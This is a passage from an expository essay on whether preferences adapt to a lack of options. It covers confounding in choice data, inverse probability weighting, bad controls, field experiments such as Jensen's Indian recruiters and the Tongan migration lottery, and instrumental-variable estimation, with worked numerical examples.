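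They set out when the problem can be ignored. Let Pr(i | C) be the share of recorded choices from set C that go to option i, and let Pr(i | a, C) be the probability that person a would choose i from C. The recorded share equals the average of Pr(i | a, C) over the whole population if at least one of these conditions holds for every person, set and option:

- Pr(C | a) = Pr(C), so that who a person is does not affect which set she faces.
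- Pr(i | a, C) = Pr(i | C), so that everyone facing the same set has the same preferences.

The recorded share can differ from the population average when women differ in what they want and what they want affects where they live. Both are true in the region with one job town.

Their example is about pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat with probability 1/4, and three-quarters are dog people, for whom that probability is 3/4. Adding a fish to the options does not change either group's preferences. But cat people see the set {cat, dog} with probability 3/4 and {cat, dog, fish} with probability 1/4, while for dog people these probabilities are reversed. For 1,600 people, this gives the following numbers.

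| Choice set | Cat people | Dog people | Choose a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 of 600, or 1/2 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 of 1,000, or 7/10 |

If everyone had faced the same set, 5/8 would have chosen a dog, whichever set it was. In the records, adding a fish appears to make dogs more attractive, but only because dog people are more likely to see the set with the fish. A model that included this false effect would predict held-out data from the same source better than one that left it out. Its predictions would be wrong once someone changed how the sets were assigned, as a policy of restoring options does.

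Tomlinson and colleagues also prove (Theorem 2) that a population of people with fixed utilities could produce any pattern of choice probabilities, provided that choice sets can depend on the chooser. They construct one type of person for each possible choice set, give that type utilities that reproduce the recorded choices from that set, and stipulate that people of that type never face any other set. With n options, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 types.

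Choice researchers call it a "context effect" when the options on offer change what a person prefers. Adaptation to a lack of options can be seen as a context effect that develops over years. If so, the theorem implies that, without information about the choosers, people whose preferences never changed could have produced a record that looks exactly like adaptation.

Two surveys of travel in San Francisco, which researchers had often used to demonstrate context effects, suggest that this happens in practice. In the survey on commuting, 72% of 1,661 people drove alone when their options were driving alone, sharing a car or taking public transport. Among the 829 people who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. Having a bicycle available is unlikely to have made driving more appealing. The compilers of the data had inferred each person's options from their circumstances, counting driving as available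 if the person had a licence and a car in the household, and walking if the destination was less than four miles away. People with different options therefore also differed in their circumstances.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested this by comparing how well several models fitted the commuting data. Allowing for context effects improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 85 points. Once the models included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement was 20 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the survey on shopping trips, the improvement fell from 96 points to 29 (p = 0.36). They conclude that confounding is the more likely explanation, which seems right, although a p-value of 0.08 does not rule out a small real effect.

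They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true preferences and gradually increased the confounding. As the confounding increased, three standard models predicted choices better on held-out data with the same confounding, but worse on data with randomly assigned choice sets. A developer who checked only the ordinary held-out data would have thought the models were improving.

More recent work finds related problems in other kinds of preference data. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) points out that a dataset includes a comparison between two items only if both were available and the person encountered or considered both. An analyst who ignores this can mistake exposure for taste. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that language-model preference data can have a similar confounder when a trait such as a user's expertise affects both what the user asks about and which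 answers the user prefers.

### Weighting and regression controls

If researchers have recorded whatever sorted people into their options, they can correct for it. One method is inverse probability weighting, for which *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the formula

E[Y(d)] = E[ Y × I(D = d) / P(D = d | L) ]

L again stands for the recorded confounders, and I(D = d) is 1 for people who received treatment d and 0 for everyone else. Each person's weight is proportional to one over the probability of the treatment she received. *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* explains that this gives more weight to people who are underrepresented in their treatment group. The idea came from survey statistics, where it corrects for some people being less likely to appear in the sample.

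Suppose a survey had somehow recorded the inclinations of the 1,000 women before any of them moved. In the town, each of the 300 career-inclined women is weighted by 1/0.75, making 400, and each of the 150 home-inclined women by 1/0.25, making 600. Elsewhere, each of the 100 career-inclined women is weighted by 1/0.25 and each of the 450 home-inclined women by 1/0.75, again making 400 and 600. The weighted share who prefer paid work is therefore 40% in both places, and the 48-point gap disappears, as it should.

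The alternative is to include people's characteristics in the choice model as regression controls. Tomlinson and colleagues adapt both methods to choice data, treating the choice set as the treatment.

| | Inverse probability weighting | Regression controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst models | How people come to face their options | How people choose |
| What the recorded characteristics must capture | Everything about a person that affects which options she faces | Everything about a person that affects what she prefers |
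| What else it needs | Positivity, and a correct model of access | A correct model of choice |
| What it estimates | Average preferences in the population | Preferences of individuals |

Regression yields more than weighting but is usually harder to justify, because few datasets fully describe what shapes a person's tastes. Weighting is most plausible when a known process assigns the options. If a ministry placed factories by a formula using population and distance to a road, a researcher with those two figures could reconstruct each village's chance of getting one. When people find their own options, by browsing a shop or moving to a town, age and schooling are unlikely to capture how they found them. An analyst can also combine the two methods. The estimate of average preferences is then right if either set of assumptions holds, but it is less precise. With many options, even the weights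 are hard to estimate, since 20 items make more than a million possible choice sets.

Hotel searches on the travel site Expedia show how much weighting can change an estimate. The dataset recorded the size of each party and other details of the search, which probably influenced which hotels the site displayed but reveal little about a traveller's tastes. Travellers' estimated dislike of high prices was strong without weights and much weaker with them. If the site displays only hotels that already suit a traveller, she can simply pick the cheapest, so she appears more concerned about price than she would if the hotels were random. But the dataset contains no choices from random sets of hotels, so nobody can check the weighted estimates directly.

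Nobody in the job town recorded the women's inclination, but a questionnaire might approximate it. Suppose that before the women moved, a questionnaire had classified 80% of each type correctly. Comparing women with the same classification and averaging the results would still give a gap of 34 points, which removes less than a third of the bias. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) examines this problem by constructing an observational dataset from real data on mathematics ability and comparing estimates with the result of a randomised study. Adjusting for test scores in the usual ways left some bias, but estimating ability and the treatment effect together gave an effect of 0.73, almost identical to the experimental result. Such a method can correct for the questionnaire's errors if the questions measure inclination and the women answered them before gaining or losing access.

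Double machine learning uses flexible prediction methods to adjust for many recorded confounders. According to *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024), it cannot reduce the bias from unrecorded confounders, and researchers cannot use data to test directly whether any exist. They have to argue the point from knowledge of the subject.

### When the control is a consequence of deprivation

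In the factory village example, the owner had chosen a place with educated workers, and schooling produced the whole 30-point gap, so controlling for schooling correctly reduces the gap to zero. This doesn't mean that controlling for everything available is the safest approach in general.

Now suppose that the factory came first, to one of two identical villages, and that parents there kept their daughters in school because there would be jobs for them. The figures are the same, but now the lack of jobs caused the whole 30-point gap through its effect on schooling. A researcher who controls for schooling still gets zero, which is now wrong. The interviews are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to know whether the schooling or the factory came first.

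Controlling for confidence can remove the adaptation that a researcher set out to measure. The researcher might control for it because confident women may be more likely both to find jobs and to say they want them. But if growing up without options makes women less confident, and they stop wanting paid work as a result, then comparing equally confident women removes that effect. The comparison can also introduce bias. A woman who is confident despite growing up without access to jobs may have had an unusually encouraging mother, who also encouraged her to want a career. Among confident women, the researcher would then be comparing women who had access to jobs with women who lacked it but had unusual encouragement.

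*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) proposes using people's stated choices in hypothetical scenarios to control for unrecorded differences between them, and illustrates this with retirement decisions. The method is sensible for tastes that people bring to a decision, but it could run into the same difficulty here. If a woman has adapted, her answers about hypothetical jobs already reflect her lack of real ones, so controlling for them would remove part of the effect.

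A system that selects its own controls from a large dataset is especially likely to make this mistake. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) found in simulations that double machine learning was sensitive to such "bad controls", and warned that the chance of accidentally including one grows with the number of variables. A value learner with thousands of facts about each user would have many consequences of deprivation among its candidate controls, and these might be among its best predictors of preference.

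The same variable is often both a consequence of past deprivation and a cause of later access. Suppose a lottery determines which 1,000 of 2,000 girls grow up near a factory. Of those who do, 800 finish secondary school, compared with 200 of the others. As adults, women with secondary schooling have a 75% chance of living near jobs, compared with 25% for the rest. Wherever they grew up, 60% of women with secondary schooling and 10% of the rest prefer paid work. Lifelong access therefore raises the share who prefer paid work from 20% to 50%, a true effect of 30 points.

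Of the women who had access throughout, 56% prefer paid work, compared with 14% of those who never had it. This 42-point gap is too large because schooling also influenced who had access as an adult. Controlling for schooling reduces the gap to zero. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* explains that ordinary regression adjustment fails in such cases because it blocks the part of the effect that runs through the confounder. Weighting avoids this by modelling each stage of access from what came before it. Among women with lifelong access, each of the 600 with schooling counts 1/0.75 times, and each of the 50 without it counts four times. This restores the original 800 women with schooling and 200 without, of whom 50% prefer paid work. The same procedure gives 20% for women who never had access, so the gap is 30 points.

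Social scientists already use this method to study lasting disadvantage. *Entwined life events* applies it to the effect of a parent's imprisonment on children's schooling, where family circumstances both precede and follow the imprisonment. *Long-term Exposure to Neighborhood Deprivation and Intimate Partner Violence Among Women* follows a British birth cohort and uses weights to account for changes in family income, parental employment and the mother's depressive symptoms. *Trajectories of Exposure to Neighborhood Deprivation* could not fit such weights into its statistical model, so it left out later family characteristics. These probably lay on the path from deprivation to violence, and including them would have made the effect look too small. Leaving them out may allow some confounding, which the study acknowledges.

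When researchers cannot tell whether disadvantage is mainly a cause or a consequence, they can at least show how much the estimate depends on the answer. *A systematic review of co-ethnic exposure and cardiometabolic outcomes*, on neighbourhoods and health, suggests that researchers may need to present results both with and without the adjustment. For the factory villages, that would mean reporting both 30 points and zero, and stating the assumption about the schools behind each figure.

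Weighting by stages also requires the researcher to have recorded everything that affects both access and preferences at each stage. In the job town, where women take the jobs because of an unrecorded inclination, no reweighting of the 1,000 interviews would recover the true effect of zero. The researcher could recover it only if something other than the women's inclinations determined who got the jobs.

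## What have experiments that give people new options found about their preferences?

A lottery could separate access to jobs from the women's inclinations. Of the 1,000 women in the job-town example, 400 were career-inclined. If a lottery had given 500 of the 1,000 access to the jobs, about 200 of the winners and 200 of the losers would have been career-inclined. About 40% of each group would then prefer paid work, and an interviewer would correctly find no effect. Random assignment makes the selection-bias term in the formula for the observed gap zero on average, even for traits that nobody has recorded. It also guarantees positivity, because everyone who enters the lottery has a chance of winning. Any remaining gap is due to either access or chance, and the standard error can be used to estimate how large a gap chance could plausibly produce.

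Researchers have run few experiments that give people a new option and then measure what they want, and the best-known ones have had mixed results. Young women in India wanted fewer children after recruiters publicized office jobs. Tongans who won a lottery for the right to live in New Zealand had much the same attitudes to risk, time and markets ten years later as those who lost. Young Americans gave different answers about work and family depending on the constraints a survey described.

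### Recruiters in Indian villages

In the early 2000s, call centres and other outsourcing firms were hiring quickly in Indian cities. They paid about twice what people with similar schooling earned elsewhere, but hardly anyone in the countryside knew about the jobs. The economist Robert Jensen used this lack of awareness to run an experiment, reported in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions* (2012). He listed villages that recruiters did not normally visit, in districts 50 to 150 km from Delhi, and randomly assigned 80 to receive recruiters and 80 to a control group.

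Once a year for three years, a recruiter held a women-only session of four to six hours in each treatment village. It covered which firms were hiring, what they paid, how to apply and how to handle an interview. Between visits, any woman from the village could ask the recruiter for free help. Recruiters had to say that the jobs were competitive and that a place wasn't guaranteed. Interviewers surveyed about 20 randomly chosen households in every village before the first visit and three years later, whether or not anyone in the household had attended a session. They also traced people who had left home to work or marry.

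These were the results for women who were 15 to 21 at the start and 18 to 24 at the end:

| Outcome after three years | Control villages | Difference in treatment villages |
|---|---|---|
| Works in outsourcing | 0.4% | +4.6 points |
| Works for pay away from home | 21% | +2.4 points |
| Married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Has had a child | 43% | −5.7 points |
| Number of children wanted | 3.0 | −0.35 |
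| Expects to work for pay before marriage | 30% | +13 points |
| Expects to after marriage, before children | 19% | +10 points |
| Expects to while children are young | 4.5% | +2.9 points (not significant) |
| Expects to once children are grown | 23% | +11 points |

Men of the same age showed no significant change in work, marriage or the number of children they wanted. The recruiters helped only women, so we would expect this result if their help caused the differences.

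Not all of these outcomes measure the woman's own preferences. Jensen points out that her parents may decide when she marries and her husband may decide when they have children, so the delays could reflect a change in what any of them wanted. Parents in the treatment villages expected their daughters to marry about nine months later than parents elsewhere expected.

The answers about future work are also hard to interpret. Jensen sometimes describes them as a desire to work, and so does *Improving Labor Market Opportunities to Increase Women's Employment and Education in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. But the interviewers asked whether a woman *expected* to work for pay. A constrained woman, who had wanted a job all along, would answer no if she knew of no jobs and yes once a recruiter told her about some, even though her preference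 hadn't changed.

The question about work before marriage also has a selection problem, because it applies only to single women and the visits affected who was single. About 29 of every 100 women in the control villages had not married, compared with about 34 in the treatment villages. If the extra five all expected to work, and the other 29 answered as the single women in the control villages did, the share expecting to work would be 40% instead of 30%, which would account for 10 of the 13 points. This is the worst case, and the true distortion is probably smaller.

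The number of children a woman would like to have is better evidence because it measures a wish, and 1,226 of the 1,278 women answered, married or not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 0.5 fewer children. Most of the change must have occurred among women who did not have an outsourcing job, though they may have hoped for one. If only the additional 4.6% of women who worked in outsourcing had changed their minds, each would have had to want seven or eight fewer children, but women in the control villages wanted three on average.

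This result fits the idea that women had adapted to a life without such work, and that some wanted a different life once the work seemed possible. It also fits Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay constant. Jensen starts from the standard economic argument that a mother gives up more by having a child when she could earn a good wage, so she might want fewer children even if she valued children and income as before. He could not tell whether the women's wishes would last, because the final interviews took place only three years after the first.

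### A migration lottery in Tonga

New Zealand lets 250 Tongans settle permanently each year, chosen from applicants by lottery. Applicants must be between 18 and 45 and meet requirements on English, health and character. Winners have six months to get a full-time job offer in New Zealand, and can then move with their spouse and children. The lottery assigns the chance to move at random, and no researcher set it up to study preferences, so it is a natural experiment.

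In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) followed up people who had applied between 2002 and 2005, when about 8% of applicants won. They interviewed 203 winners, of whom 194 had moved, and 182 losers. About a decade after applying, the winners were earning an average of NZ$410 a week and the losers NZ$126. The migrants had also spent years in a more individualistic, market-oriented society, away from parents and siblings who could not come with them.

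To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked applicants to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and to say whether they would leave a secure job for one with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by 20%. Those who took the longer survey also chose one of eight imaginary businesses, and a coin toss determined how much real money they received. The safest business paid 10 pa'anga (the Tongan currency) either way, while the riskiest paid 40 or nothing. To measure patience, the researchers asked whether people would prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later. They also asked four questions about beliefs that support a market economy, such as that effort is rewarded and that other people can be trusted.

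The table gives some of the estimated effects of moving to New Zealand, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Lottery losers | Effect of migrating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.2 | +0.02 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Would take the risky job | 52% | +0.1 points | −19 to +19 points |
| Prefers NZ$1,000 now to NZ$1,500 in a year | 25% | −5 points | −21 to +11 points |
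| Pro-market beliefs (0–4) | 2.2 | +0.18 | −0.25 to +0.60 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, nor is the effect on any other measure of risk preferences, time preferences or market beliefs. Gibson and colleagues conclude that economists can keep treating such preferences as stable when they model migration.

Judging by the intervals, self-rated willingness to take risks probably changed little. But migration could have made people 15 percentage points more or less likely to take the risky job, and the study might well have missed it. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out moderate effects. They also tested 20 outcomes together, including measures from a game about trust within families, and again found no sign of an effect (p = 0.74). They calculate that this test would have detected a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in all the outcomes at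 once. It would have been much less likely to detect a change in only one of them.

Despite random assignment, the comparison can also be biased if the people interviewed differ from those who entered the lottery. After a long and expensive search, the researchers located 64% of the applicants who had moved to New Zealand. Winners and losers were similar overall in age, sex and place of birth, though the losers were slightly older. But the researchers had little other information from before the lottery to compare, and migrants who were hard to find may have had different attitudes to risk.

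However, the study's main limitation as evidence about adaptation is that everyone in it had applied to leave Tonga, so they had all wanted the option before anyone received it. A Tongan who had stopped wanting to emigrate because it seemed impossible would not have applied. The study therefore excludes the people most like Elster's fox, and its participants were not asked about the kind of desire that the fox gave up.

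### Describing a different workplace to young Americans

Pedulla and Thébaud (2015) ran a survey experiment, reported in *Can We Finish the Revolution*, on how people would prefer to arrange work and family life. On The Society Pages, a sociology website, they explain why ordinary data leave these preferences unclear. Some people may settle for a traditional division of work because their options are limited, while others may hold deep and possibly internalised beliefs about what men and women should do. Both groups can end up living the same way, like the constrained and adapted women in the village without jobs.

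Pedulla and Thébaud surveyed a nationally representative sample of unmarried, childless Americans aged 18 to 32, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Majority of young women and men prefer egalitarian relationships study shows* (2015). They randomly varied the constraints the survey described. Some respondents could choose an egalitarian relationship, in which partners share earning and care equally, and others could not. For some, the survey also described workplace policies that make it easier to combine a job with a family.

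When respondents could choose the egalitarian relationship, a majority did so, regardless of gender or education. Describing supportive policies changed women's preferences more than men's. Pedulla and Thébaud conclude that work and family decisions that look traditional depend largely on the constraints of current workplaces.

Only part of this is evidence that preferences responded to constraints. Nobody can choose the egalitarian relationship if it isn't an option in the survey, so some increase is inevitable when it is added, and the respondents might have wanted it all along. The effect of describing the policies is more informative, because people offered the same arrangements can choose differently when they believe that an employer would support them.

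Even so, the experiment can't show that an adaptation was reversed. The survey didn't change the respondents' own workplaces. A woman who changes her answer within minutes of reading about better policies probably already had a view about what she would want under good conditions, and the survey reminded her to assume them. That is more likely than her having lost a lifelong preference for staying at home. She resembles the constrained woman, or the woman in the earlier example who would take a job if it came with childcare. Her stated ideal depends partly on the conditions she has in mind when she answers.

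### Why the results differ

The length of exposure does not explain the pattern. Reading a survey takes minutes, the recruiters' visits lasted a little over two years, and the Tongan migrants had spent about nine years in New Zealand. If preferences only needed time to change, the migrants' preferences should have changed the most.

The Indian study measured young women's wishes for children and careers. These are preferences about particular ways of living, and news of a job is directly relevant to them. The Tongan study measured willingness to take risks, which is a much more general trait, and it is less clear why a higher income should change it. In a review that Gibson and colleagues cite, Chuang and Schechter note that many studies have found no change in risk and time preferences after changes in income, employment, health or family. Some studies of disasters and violence have found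 changes, though the results are inconsistent. Adaptive preferences are usually about particular things that people lack, so the Indian study is more relevant to them than the Tongan one.

But the kind of preference is not a complete explanation either. Gibson and colleagues took their questions about market beliefs from a study of squatters in Argentina by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky. Squatters who had received legal title to their land later held stronger pro-market beliefs than those who had not, by 0.53 on the combined measure. The Tongan estimate was 0.18, but its interval includes 0.53, so the two results may not conflict. If they do, different starting points could be one reason. Only 33% of the squatters without titles believed that people can succeed on their own, compared with about 80% of the Tongans who lost the lottery, so the belief had less room to spread in Tonga.

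Age may matter too. The Indian women were between 15 and 21 when the recruiters arrived, and most had not yet married. The Tongans were typically in their late twenties or early thirties when they moved, and many had families. Stigler and Becker's theory also predicts a larger response among the young. Jensen's experiment can't test this, because the jobs were open almost exclusively to young, unmarried women with secondary schooling. Older women had little reason to respond, even if they were able to change.

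Another explanation is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. The published results imply that the number of children Indian women wanted fell by about 0.27 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person). If winning the Tongan lottery had changed people's willingness to take risks by the same number of standard deviations, Gibson and colleagues would have had about a 63% chance of finding a significant effect, given the standard error they report. For market beliefs, the chance would have been about 47%. So even if preferences were equally changeable in both populations, one experiment could easily have found an effect and the other none.

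Given all these differences, the studies do not show that some preferences adapt and others are fixed. To test that, a researcher would have to measure both kinds in the same people. The evidence would have been much stronger if Jensen's interviewers had also played the coin-toss game with the Indian women and found that the number of children they wanted changed while their attitudes to risk did not.

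### An offer changes several things at once

Randomisation shows that the offer caused the difference, but not which part of the offer did. The recruiters provided information about jobs and wages, lessons in how to apply, and a contact in the city. Women who took jobs also gained an income and the status of office work. Jensen thinks this status may matter because people in many countries attach less stigma to women doing office work than manual work. He doesn't assume that factory or farm jobs would have had the same effect, so the results may not apply to the village where a garment factory might open.

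Other people's outsourcing jobs are unlikely to be the main reason the young women wanted fewer children. A mother's job, for example, could have changed her daughter's prospects through the mother's earnings or new influence at home. Jensen therefore looked separately at young women in households where nobody else had the ten years of schooling that the jobs usually required. They wanted 0.38 fewer children than similar women in the control villages, almost the same difference as in the whole sample. Women in these households did not report a greater say in decisions, and the households did not spend noticeably more or receive more gifts from outside, although Jensen warns that household spending is hard to measure.

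This leaves the young woman's own prospects, which still combine money, knowledge and status. Money alone can have some of the same effects. Jensen cites an experiment in Malawi by Baird, McIntosh and Özler that gave girls cash with no conditions. After two years, their marriage rate had fallen by 7.9 percentage points and their birth rate by 6.7, slightly more than in the Indian villages. Malawi is a different setting, but the comparison suggests that women may marry later without having become more interested in work. An experiment could separate some of these factors by sending recruiters to one group of villages, giving a second group only information about the jobs, and giving a third cash.

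The same difficulty affects results that show no change. Migration from Tonga roughly tripled people's earnings, which might have made them more willing to take risks. It also took them away from relatives who could help if a risk went badly. The share who spoke at least weekly with a particular parent or sibling fell by about 35 percentage points. If higher income encouraged risk-taking and weaker family support discouraged it, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the study would have found no change.

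### When everyone gets the option

A woman's preference may depend on her neighbours' options as well as her own, but a trial usually gives an option to only a small part of a population. In a simple invented model, let s be the share of women in a village who want paid work, and let D be 1 for a woman who has access to a job and 0 for one who doesn't. Her chance of wanting paid work is

0.10 + 0.05 × D + 0.5 × s

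If nobody has access, s settles at 20%, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. If one woman gains access, her neighbours still want what they wanted before, so her chance rises only from 20% to 25%. If every woman gains access, each one's new wish also influences the others, and s rises to 30%, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The effect is therefore 5 points in a trial on individuals and 10 points when every woman gains access. Even perfect randomisation of individuals would not reveal this difference, because the trial never gives every woman access.

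Jensen's design captures part of this influence, because he assigned whole villages, so neighbours could hear about the jobs together. The share of adults who thought it acceptable for married women to work away from home rose by 4.3 percentage points, from 7.1% in the control villages. But village women commonly marry men from other villages, most of which the recruiters had not visited, and a woman's wish to work after marriage may depend partly on what her future in-laws would accept. If recruiters visited every village, the in-laws' views might change too. Young women with good jobs might also be more sought after as brides, which Jensen notes could lead to earlier marriages. A national programme might therefore delay marriage less than the trial did, or even make it earlier.

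There is some evidence that people's response to a new option depends on what they believe about others. In a later survey experiment, which they summarised for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2016), Thébaud and Pedulla asked whether access to supportive work-family policies would make young men prefer more egalitarian relationships. They distinguished between a man's belief that other men *should* have such relationships and his belief that other men *want* them. Thébaud reports on The Society Pages that men's resistance depended on what they thought was the norm among other men. If so, an experiment that describes a policy to one man at a time could underestimate the policy's effect if it became common and men saw others using it.

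Real policies do not guarantee this. In a draft on when such policies work, Thebaud and Pedulla (2017) note that both men's and women's use of them varies widely across workplaces that offer them. Some employees may fear that taking leave will make them look less committed to the job. Leave can therefore seem unavailable even when an employer offers it, so a yes-or-no record of whether it is offered could violate consistency.

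Spillovers can also weaken an effect. As J-PAL notes, the Indian recruiters' visits created no new jobs. The recruiters made about 900 placements over three years, including some women more than once, and may have displaced applicants elsewhere. So few placements probably had little effect on the control villages. If recruiters visited every Indian village, far more women would apply for the same jobs, and most of them would be disappointed. Jensen accepts that his recruiters may already have made people too optimistic. The experiment showed how women's wishes changed over three years while the jobs seemed attainable, but not whether those wishes would survive repeated rejection.

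## Can an instrumental variable reach the people whose preferences adapted most?

People who receive an offer do not always take it up. In Jensen's trial, three years of recruiters' visits raised the share of young women working in outsourcing by only about five percentage points. If a researcher studied how holding such a job changes what a woman wants by comparing women who took jobs with women who did not, the selection bias that random assignment had removed would return, because the women decided for themselves whether to apply. Economists instead use the offer as an instrument, a variable that shifts access to an option and that they assume affects preferences only through that access. This method can give a sound estimate for the people who accept because of the offer, but they may not include those who have stopped wanting the option.

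### A randomised job offer

Suppose a lottery offers factory jobs to 1,000 of 2,000 women. Some of the others find work elsewhere. A year later, interviewers ask every woman whether she holds a job and whether she wants to work for pay throughout her life.

| | Offered a job | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a job | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Want lifelong work | 38% | 32% | 6 points |

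Let Z = 1 if a woman gets an offer and Y = 1 if she wants lifelong work. D has so far stood for having the option, but now it stands for taking it up, so D = 1 if she holds a job. There are four possible types of women, defined by whether they would hold a job if they got an offer and whether they would hold one if they didn't.

| Type | If offered | If not offered | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
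| Compliers | Job | No job | 30% |
| Always-takers | Job | Job | 10% |
| Never-takers | No job | No job | 60% |
| Defiers | No job | Job | 0% (by assumption) |

A woman who got an offer and has a job could be a complier or an always-taker, and we can't tell which. But the lottery makes women with and without offers alike on average, so we can work out the share of each type from the interviews. If there are no defiers, the 10% of women without an offer who hold jobs are always-takers, and the 60% of women with an offer who have no job are never-takers. The remaining 30% of women are compliers.

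The method needs four assumptions. Relevance requires the offer to change how many women hold jobs, which the 30-point difference confirms. Independence requires the women with offers to be like the women without them, and the lottery ensures this apart from chance differences. The exclusion restriction requires the offer to affect a woman's wishes only by changing whether she holds a job, and monotonicity requires that there be no defiers.

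If all four hold, the offer cannot have changed the wishes of never-takers or always-takers, because it did not change whether they work. The 6-point difference in wishes must therefore come entirely from compliers:

6 points = 0.30 × (effect on compliers) + 0.60 × 0 + 0.10 × 0

The effect on compliers is the Wald ratio, the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in take-up, which is 6/30, or 20 percentage points. Each group of 1,000 women includes about 300 compliers, and having a job raises the number of them who want lifelong work by 60.

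Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the ratio equals the average effect on compliers, which they named the local average treatment effect. The ratio would apply to the whole population if the treatment had the same effect on everyone, as researchers had often assumed. That assumption fails for a yes-or-no preference, such as whether a woman wants lifelong work. A job can make her start wanting it, stop wanting it, or leave her wish unchanged, so a uniform effect would have to be 100, −100 or 0 points, and an average of 20 points means that the effect differs between women.

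In a well-known application, Angrist used the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) explains that some men volunteered whatever their lottery number and others avoided service even when drafted. The lottery therefore gives the effect on men who served because of their number, while randomly assigning service itself would give the average effect for everyone. The difference matters less when most people comply, as 80% do in the worked example in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, compared with only 30% in the job example.

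### The women who turn the job down

Never-takers include constrained, settled and adapted women. A constrained woman may turn down the job because her husband forbids it or because nobody else can look after her children, while an adapted woman has little reason to accept it. Compliers may have adapted too, but not enough to refuse the offer. The women whose preferences adapted most are therefore likely to be among the never-takers, although the interviews cannot confirm this.

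Suppose that 200 of the 600 never-takers in the offered group would come to want lifelong work if they spent a year in the factory, or that none would. The interviews would be the same in both cases, and the ratio would still be 20 points, because none of the 600 spent a year there. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) makes the general point that researchers never observe never-takers' outcomes under treatment. Positivity holds for the offer, since every woman had a chance of getting one, but fails for the job, which no never-taker holds. The data are therefore consistent with a wide range of averages for the whole population. A value learner that added 20 points to its forecast for every woman without a job would be using a result about women who accept job offers to make forecasts about women who refuse them.

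Whether someone is a never-taker or a complier also depends on the offer. A woman who would work only if the job came with childcare is a never-taker in a lottery for jobs without childcare, but a complier in a lottery for jobs that include it. Hull and colleagues note that two natural experiments in the same population can give different answers even when both are valid, since each may change the behavior of different people.

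### When the offer itself changes what women want

The exclusion restriction is doubtful in the job example, because a woman can decline an offer and still be affected by it. She has learned that an employer would hire her. Her daughter may ask why she said no, and her neighbours may begin to talk about women having jobs as ordinary. She might want a job later, or she might defend her refusal by becoming more attached to staying at home.

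Because there are twice as many never-takers as compliers, each percentage point by which the offer alone raises the wish for lifelong work among never-takers adds 0.60/0.30, or 2 points, to the ratio. If the offer alone persuaded 60 of the 600 never-takers to want lifelong work, that would account for the whole 6-point difference. Holding a job would then have had no effect on compliers, but a researcher would still report an effect of 20 points.

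Always-takers can cause the same problem. A woman who would have found work anyway may get a better job through the lottery, or one that her family respects more. In *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, Jones uses simple examples to show that the exclusion restriction is likely to fail for always-takers and never-takers in some common settings, so the ratio can't be interpreted as an effect on compliers. Randomising the offer does not help because, as Imbens and Angrist point out, random assignment makes the instrument independent of who would take part, but not necessarily of the outcomes people would have.

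The lottery can also affect women through their neighbours' jobs. If it assigns offers to whole villages, a never-taker in a village with offers lives among women of whom 40% have jobs, compared with 10% elsewhere. *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) analyses this problem with the example of a school health programme, where pupils who could not take a medicine might still be affected when their classmates took it. With such spillovers, the ratio mixes effects on compliers, always-takers and never-takers.

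An implausible estimate can show that exclusion has failed. In Jensen's trial, the ratio would be 7.6 fewer wanted children per complier, because the visits also changed the wishes of women who took no outsourcing job. A researcher can also check women who could not have accepted the offer, such as those without the schooling the job requires. If the offer changes their wishes, exclusion fails for them and probably for others. Even if it doesn't, exclusion may still fail for women who could have accepted.

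An offer may change the preferences of a woman who turns it down for now, and that effect matters in a study of adaptation. Similarly, a ladder might change the mind of Elster's fox before he had tasted a grape. The exclusion restriction assumes that the offer has no such effect. If the aim is to learn what happens when the option opens, the offer itself can be the treatment. Its average effect is 6 points, which includes never-takers and requires no exclusion restriction. But this estimate covers only one kind of offer over one year, and an average cannot show whose preferences changed.

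Monotonicity is easier to defend, though not certain. Some families might tolerate a daughter's informal sewing job as long as nobody remarks on it, but a public offer of factory work could start an argument that ends with her staying at home, which would make her a defier. The interviews would fit a population with 35% compliers, 5% defiers, 5% always-takers and 55% never-takers. If a job raised the wish for lifelong work by 30 points among compliers and 90 among defiers, the difference between the groups would be 0.35 × 30 − 0.05 × 90 = 6 points. The ratio would again be 20, although the true effect on compliers is 30.

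Monotonicity restricts only who takes the job. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) notes that the effects can still differ from person to person. Imbens and Angrist consider the assumption fundamentally untestable and give a case where it probably fails. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. If the more generous official would reject some applicants whom the stricter one would accept, there are defiers. Kowalski, in *Counting Defiers*, drops the assumption and develops ways to estimate the number of defiers using an explicit model of the randomisation. In a village where no woman can get a job without an offer, there can be no defiers or always-takers, so monotonicity holds automatically and only compliers and never-takers remain.

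### Temperature and the wish for sons in India

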